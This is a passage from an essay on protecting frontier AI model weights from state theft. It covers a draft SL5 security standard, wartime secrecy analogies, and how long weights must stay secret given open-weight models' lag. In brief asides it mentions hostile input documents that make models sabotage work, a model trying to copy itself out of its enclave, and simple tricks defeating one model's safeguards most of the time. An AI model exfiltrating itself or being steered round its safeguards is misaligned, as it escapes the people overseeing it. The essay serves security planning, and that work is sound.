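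If checking worked as well on a leading model as it did on the small one, the company could let out 200 times as much and serve about 3.7 million people. That could be a respectable business, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could not serve them all within the limit. Building more data centers, each with its own cap, might not help much, because an intruder who found a way into one could probably use it in the others and take a different part of the file from each.

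The estimate pessimistically assumes that the thief gets into the servers, but it also optimistically assumes that he has no other way to get the weights out.

### What the SL5 draft would build

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed plan for recreating the old barriers. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in 2025, wrote this first draft with help from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and from Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the NSA. The people acknowledged in it do not necessarily endorse all of it.

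The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore focuses on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

#### Isolation in place of distance

Los Alamos was secure partly because it was remote. The draft proposes a similar isolation for AI companies, which would train and use their most sensitive models on machines with no connection to any outside network. A company could still link its own sites by encrypted lines, with two encryption devices from different manufacturers at each connection in case one has a flaw.

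The buildings would follow many of the rules that American intelligence agencies use for their secure rooms. The rooms would have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Staff would enter through two interlocking doors, so that nobody could slip in behind them. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals that can reveal what it is doing, so the cabinets that hold the weights would need enough shielding to cut the signals' power by a factor of ten billion.

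The draft allows no publicly accessible systems on the protected network, so a company could not sell access to a model it kept there. The task force has internal research in mind, because it expects that once models can do most AI research by themselves, their owners will get more value from using them for that research than from selling access.

A company could still sell weaker models from ordinary data centers if it kept its most valuable weights off those machines. But companies don't always give their public and restricted models different weights. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and limited Claude Mythos 5 to invited users. The two models had the same weights and different safeguards, so anyone who stole Fable 5's file would also have had Mythos 5.

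#### A narrow exit in place of bulk

Inside the isolated network, the weights would sit in smaller zones called weight enclaves. Researchers elsewhere on the network could send the model questions and get answers while the file stayed in its enclave, much as a hardware security module uses a key without letting anyone read it.

A hardware limit on data leaving the enclave protects the model file as bulk protected a uranium plant. The task force wants the limit low enough to stop a theft even if nobody detects it, but hasn't yet decided how low that is. This approach depends on the file being much larger than the answers that have to leave. To stay under the limit, a company could remove the model's written reasoning from each answer or have the model combine many results into a summary.

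Such a limit would also keep engineers from accidentally moving a copy of the weights to a less protected network, as Microsoft's engineers may have done with its signing key.

Working with the weights would become much more awkward. Each enclave would have to be in a single building, and any transfer above the limit would have to go by encrypted drive. The task force concedes that these restrictions may make it impossible to train one model across several sites. The company would also have to test and approve every program before engineers could try it out next to the weights. This would slow down research and be a particular problem for a business that has to repair faults while customers are waiting.

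#### Few people, always in pairs

Wartime laboratories investigated their staff and controlled who could go where. Under the draft, a company's employees would fall into five levels according to how close they get to the weights. All would fill in a form modeled on the one for US government security clearances. Those at the top level would also sit for interviews, go through new checks about every 13 months and accept restrictions on what they did after leaving. Only they could enter the sensitive rooms without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. Two people would have to approve important operations on the weights.

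A company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and the task force leaves open whether private vetting will ever be good enough. Private vetting would also be expensive. Many good engineers would turn down a job with such conditions, and privacy laws in states such as California restrict how closely an employer can watch its staff.

But rules about people may protect weights better than they protected the bomb. Klaus Fuchs could have carried the main idea of the plutonium bomb out of Los Alamos in his head, but a disloyal employee stealing weights has to move a file.

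#### Vetted hardware

The Manhattan Project built its own plants, but an AI company buys chips that pass through many hands before reaching its data center, and a spy agency could tamper with them on the way. Under the draft, companies would inspect components for signs of tampering, vet their suppliers and their suppliers' suppliers, and buy from more than one source where they could.

The draft also calls for chips that nobody sells yet. These would block unapproved programs, encrypt everything they sent to other chips, and hide the weights even from the host computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these features but rely on the host computer's main processor for part of the protection, and Nvidia excludes physical attacks from its security claims.

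Designers have to include such features before a chip goes into production, so a company that wants them by 2028 has to persuade its suppliers years earlier. It might then have fewer chips to choose from than competitors who care less about security.

#### Data coming in

AI companies also face a problem that weapons laboratories mostly didn't. They constantly bring in text and code from outside, and a hostile document can make a model misbehave or sabotage its work. Under the draft, outside data would all stay in a separate area until software had screened it and people had reviewed anything the software flagged. The task force acknowledges that no known screening method is good enough against a skilled attacker. This quarantine would also prevent a model on the protected network from looking things up on the live internet, which many commercial agents now do all day.

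Unlike a bomb, the model might also try to copy itself out. The task force expects its defenses against spies to help with this, but has left specific measures for later versions.

### Where the leading companies stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below security level 3 (SL3), which is meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders but not the leading state intelligence services. Reuters said it could not verify the report, in an article The Jerusalem Post carried as *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*.

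*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". An earlier essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading companies at roughly SL3.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. The objection is partly fair, since an outsider can miss both defenses and weaknesses, and probably couldn't tell whether a company was exactly at SL3 or slightly below it.

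Anthropic's own assessment of whether it could stop a determined state, though, is close to RAND's. Faisal reports that in an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic described its security as not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. It added that no leading developer could stop them, and that it was investing heavily to do so. Its monitoring at that point didn't cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computing clusters.

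The developers that sell some of the world's most capable models are at least two security levels short of what the task force wants by 2028 or 2029. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies could do much more and that someone should require them to. Cost is one reason they might not do it voluntarily. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli account of the same report, warned that stronger security could be very expensive for them.

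### Is SL5 attainable?

The task force believes companies can reach SL5 if they start now. Much of what it proposes already exists, such as the isolated networks and shielded rooms that governments run. A device that limits the flow of data is also far simpler than the software it protects against. This simplicity is valuable because an attacker who finds a flaw in a large program can't use it to push more data through a line than the line can physically carry.

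Others, including some of the experts RAND interviewed, doubt that anyone can protect a file for long while people are using it. The online commenter jbash doubts that it would stay safe for two years. A good deal of evidence supports them. The weights have to be unencrypted inside the chips during calculation, and the NSA lost its hacking tools despite its strict vetting. A state that made the theft a top priority would also look for ways around the egress limit, such as bribing a guard or tampering with a shipment of chips.

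Small risks also add up over two years. If the chance of a successful theft is 2 percent a month, the chance of at least one theft in two years is about 38 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping the file secure that long, the owner would have to hold the monthly risk to about 0.4 percent, which is smaller than anyone knows how to measure.

The same Reuters account carried a New York Times report that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool to break into CIA and FBI systems. Accounts differ on whether the CIA system was classified, so the break-in isn't a clear test of an isolated network and shouldn't count for much in the argument over SL5.

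Much of the disagreement comes from people meaning different things by a file in use. The doubters are probably right about a model that answers hundreds of millions of people over the internet. Its outgoing traffic is too large for an egress limit to protect the file by itself, no company has claimed SL5 for such a service, and the draft standard doesn't cover one. If a few thousand researchers use the model on an isolated network instead, a modem-speed limit on outgoing data might be tolerable, and a thief would need inside help or tampered equipment to get the file out.

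Even for an isolated model, SL5 is still a plan. The task force doesn't know whether suitable chips will arrive in time, whether private vetting will be adequate, or whether any encryption can secure a long-distance line between two sites against a leading state. The best evidence would come from a trial in which a company built one enclave, put a worthless file of the right size in it, and invited a friendly intelligence agency to spend a year trying to steal it. The agency would need permission to recruit employees and tamper with deliveries as well as attack the software. If the agency failed, that would justify much more confidence than any checklist could.

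A company might also know how to reach SL5 and still decide against it. It would have to give up customers and research speed while its competitors kept both. And if someone stole a similarly capable model from one of those competitors, the thief would no longer need to break into the more careful company. This is the strongest argument for Neuberger's view that every leading developer should be required to have better security.

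## How long do weights need to stay secret?

A blueprint of the F-22 fighter stolen when it entered service in 2005 could have been useful to a rival for decades. AI models lose their lead much faster. If an owner has to protect a model's weights only until rivals can match them, the weights need to stay secret for far less time than a stealth aircraft's design, and for less time than Ultra, which had to stay secret for most of a war.

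### How soon rivals catch up

Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best private model sold to the public. He took each open model's score on a combined index of tests and looked for the first day a publicly available private model had scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

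A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July and 195 days behind by November 4, when the release of K3.1 Pro's weights cut the lag to 64 days. Three months is therefore the lag at one point in time, and a thief who has to rely on open models will sometimes be much further behind.

The lag also depends on the skill. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at cybersecurity in October 2026. Barry, of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it scored as well as the best private models had six to seven months earlier. In an analysis from May, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months on its index of general ability.

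*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the lag differed between two kinds of hacking test run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as private models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considered the second result weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. But a spy agency would want a model for long operations like this, so the longer lag may be more relevant.

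Open models may also look better on well-known tests than they really are. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post analyzing 17 tests, found that open models lagged closed ones by four to six months on tests with public data and eight to ten months on tests with private data. A likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or very similar ones.

All these lags are short compared with the nearly two decades China needed to put a good engine in its stealth fighter. Most of the estimates fall between three and ten months. US agencies allege that Chinese companies keep the lag short partly by distilling American models.

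#### The falling price of an old model's abilities

A stolen model also loses value because newer models do the same work for less. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. For example, a model that correctly answered 75 percent of the questions on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) found that another model did as well for 0.04 cents a question less than 18 months later.

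The lag is how long rivals take to reach the best model's level, while the price trend is how much cheaper any fixed level becomes once someone has reached it. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) used the trend to argue that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' newer models are smarter and cheaper to run.

The same argument applies to a thief who wants to compete for customers. If prices fall 13-fold a year, the abilities he stole would cost about a third as much five months later. His disadvantage would be somewhat smaller, because part of the fall probably comes from better chips and lower profit margins. But the price hardly matters to a spy agency that runs a few copies to plan break-ins.

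### How much time a theft gains

Suppose a rival would match a model on its own *L* months after the model is finished. If the rival instead steals the model *m* months after completion, it gains that capability at most *L* − *m* months sooner.

The published lags start from the day a model goes on sale, so *L* has to include the time the owner spent testing it first. If the owner tests a model for two months, and an open-weight model matches it three months after it goes on sale, *L* is five months. A model that the owner never sells should take longer to match, because rivals can't distill it, and eight months is a reasonable guess.

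| Model | *L* | Month of theft (*m*) | Most the thief can gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released, stolen on the day of release | 5 | 2 | 3 months |
| Released, stolen two months later | 5 | 4 | 1 month |
| Held back, stolen soon after training | 8 | 1 | 7 months |
| Held back, stolen late | 8 | 6 | 2 months |

Claude Mythos Preview is a real but imperfect example of a model held back. Anthropic announced it on April 7, 2026 (Chmura, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, 2026). Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it strengthened their safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Someone who stole Mythos Preview the day it was announced would have been less than five months ahead of someone who waited for GLM-5.3.

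That comparison covers one ability, and GLM-5.3 may still have been weaker overall. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote that both models could build complete exploits, programs that use software flaws to break into a computer, without human help. They also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but if they are right, anyone who waited for the free model got one with few effective restrictions.

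An owner can't know *L* in advance. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put China six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). In the later measurements, the gap was close to six months or shorter.

### What a deadline did for D-Day

Some wartime secrets had to last only until an operation was over. The Allies needed to hide where and when they would invade France only until they landed in Normandy on June 6, 1944, because the landing itself revealed both. They kept up one part of the deception afterward, pretending that a larger invasion was still coming near Calais, and the Germans held strong forces there for weeks.

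Because the secret had to last only a short time, the British government could take steps it could not have kept up for years. It closed much of the coast to visitors. In April it stopped most foreign diplomats from sending coded messages or leaving the country, a serious breach of diplomatic custom that neutral and allied governments resented.

A short deadline would help an AI company in the same way. To have a 90 percent chance of keeping its weights safe, the company could accept a monthly theft risk of about 2 percent over five months, but only 0.4 percent over two years. It could also set a looser limit on outgoing data. If it had to prevent a thief from getting a complete copy for five months instead of a year, it could let out 2.4 times as much data each day.

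The company could also save its strictest measures for the months between the end of training and release, when a thief would gain the most and no customers depend on the model. During that time it could keep the weights on an isolated network, give only a few people access and accept slower work. Once an open-weight model matches the company's model, the company could relax its protection of those weights and concentrate on newer ones. It would first have to check that no restricted model shares the same weights, as Mythos 5 did with Fable 5.

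#### Repeated theft

An AI company has to start protecting a new model while secrecy still matters for the previous one, whereas the Allies had to hide the Normandy landing only once.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every four months and holds each one back, and a spy steals each model a month after it is finished. By the figures above, each theft puts him seven months ahead of everyone who waits for open-weight models, so he steals the next model before that lead runs out and stays ahead for as long as he keeps his access. If he instead steals released models on the day they go on sale, he is ahead for three months out of every four. In general, if the company finishes a model every *k* months, he is ahead for a fraction (*L* − *m*)/*k* of the time, or all of it if that number is more than one.

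Each model's weights may need to stay secret for only five or eight months, but the company always has at least one model whose weights still need protection, so its security has to hold continuously. If the risk of theft is 2 percent a month, the chance that someone steals a given model within five months is about 10 percent, but the chance that someone steals at least one of the company's models within two years is about 38 percent.

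A company that detects a theft and shuts the thief out loses only a few months of lead. If the intruder goes undetected, the company loses that lead again with every model, so the figures for a single theft understate the value of finding intruders.

### Why a few months can matter

The published lags probably understate what a thief could get. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. A thief inside either company could take a model that was months ahead of anything on sale. Nobody outside the company can measure such a model's abilities, so the lag between public products is a poor guide to how long it would stay ahead.

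If AI sped up AI research, a lead of the same length would also give a larger advantage in ability. The length of task a model can complete is a rough measure of that advantage. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of task, in human working time, that they complete with a 50% success rate. The best private models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could. Private models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so open models lag by log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months. At that pace, a seven-month lead means tasks 2.4 times as long. If faster research halved the doubling time, the same lead would mean tasks 5.8 times as long.

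Faster progress would also make a stolen model obsolete sooner. But the limit of *L* − *m* months applies only to the lead a thief gets from running the model. If he has enough chips to also use it for his own research, his advantage could last longer than that.

For some purposes a thief needs a model only briefly. A spy agency that uses one to break into a power company can leave hidden ways back in that will still work when the model is out of date. The agency also doesn't need long to find a way in. Software developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

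A theft also takes time away from defenders. AISI describes the lag between private and open models as preparation time, when people with access to the best private models can repair software before attackers have anything as good. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for this reason, and Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders with access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen the model on the first day, the defenders would have had no head start against that service.

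Stolen weights can't be recovered when the owner's lead runs out. This matters little if a free model can do everything the stolen one can. But developers may decide never to publish weights with certain abilities, such as designing biological weapons, or governments may forbid it. Then no open model would catch up, and *L* would have no upper limit for those abilities. The owner would have to protect the weights for as long as the abilities remained dangerous.
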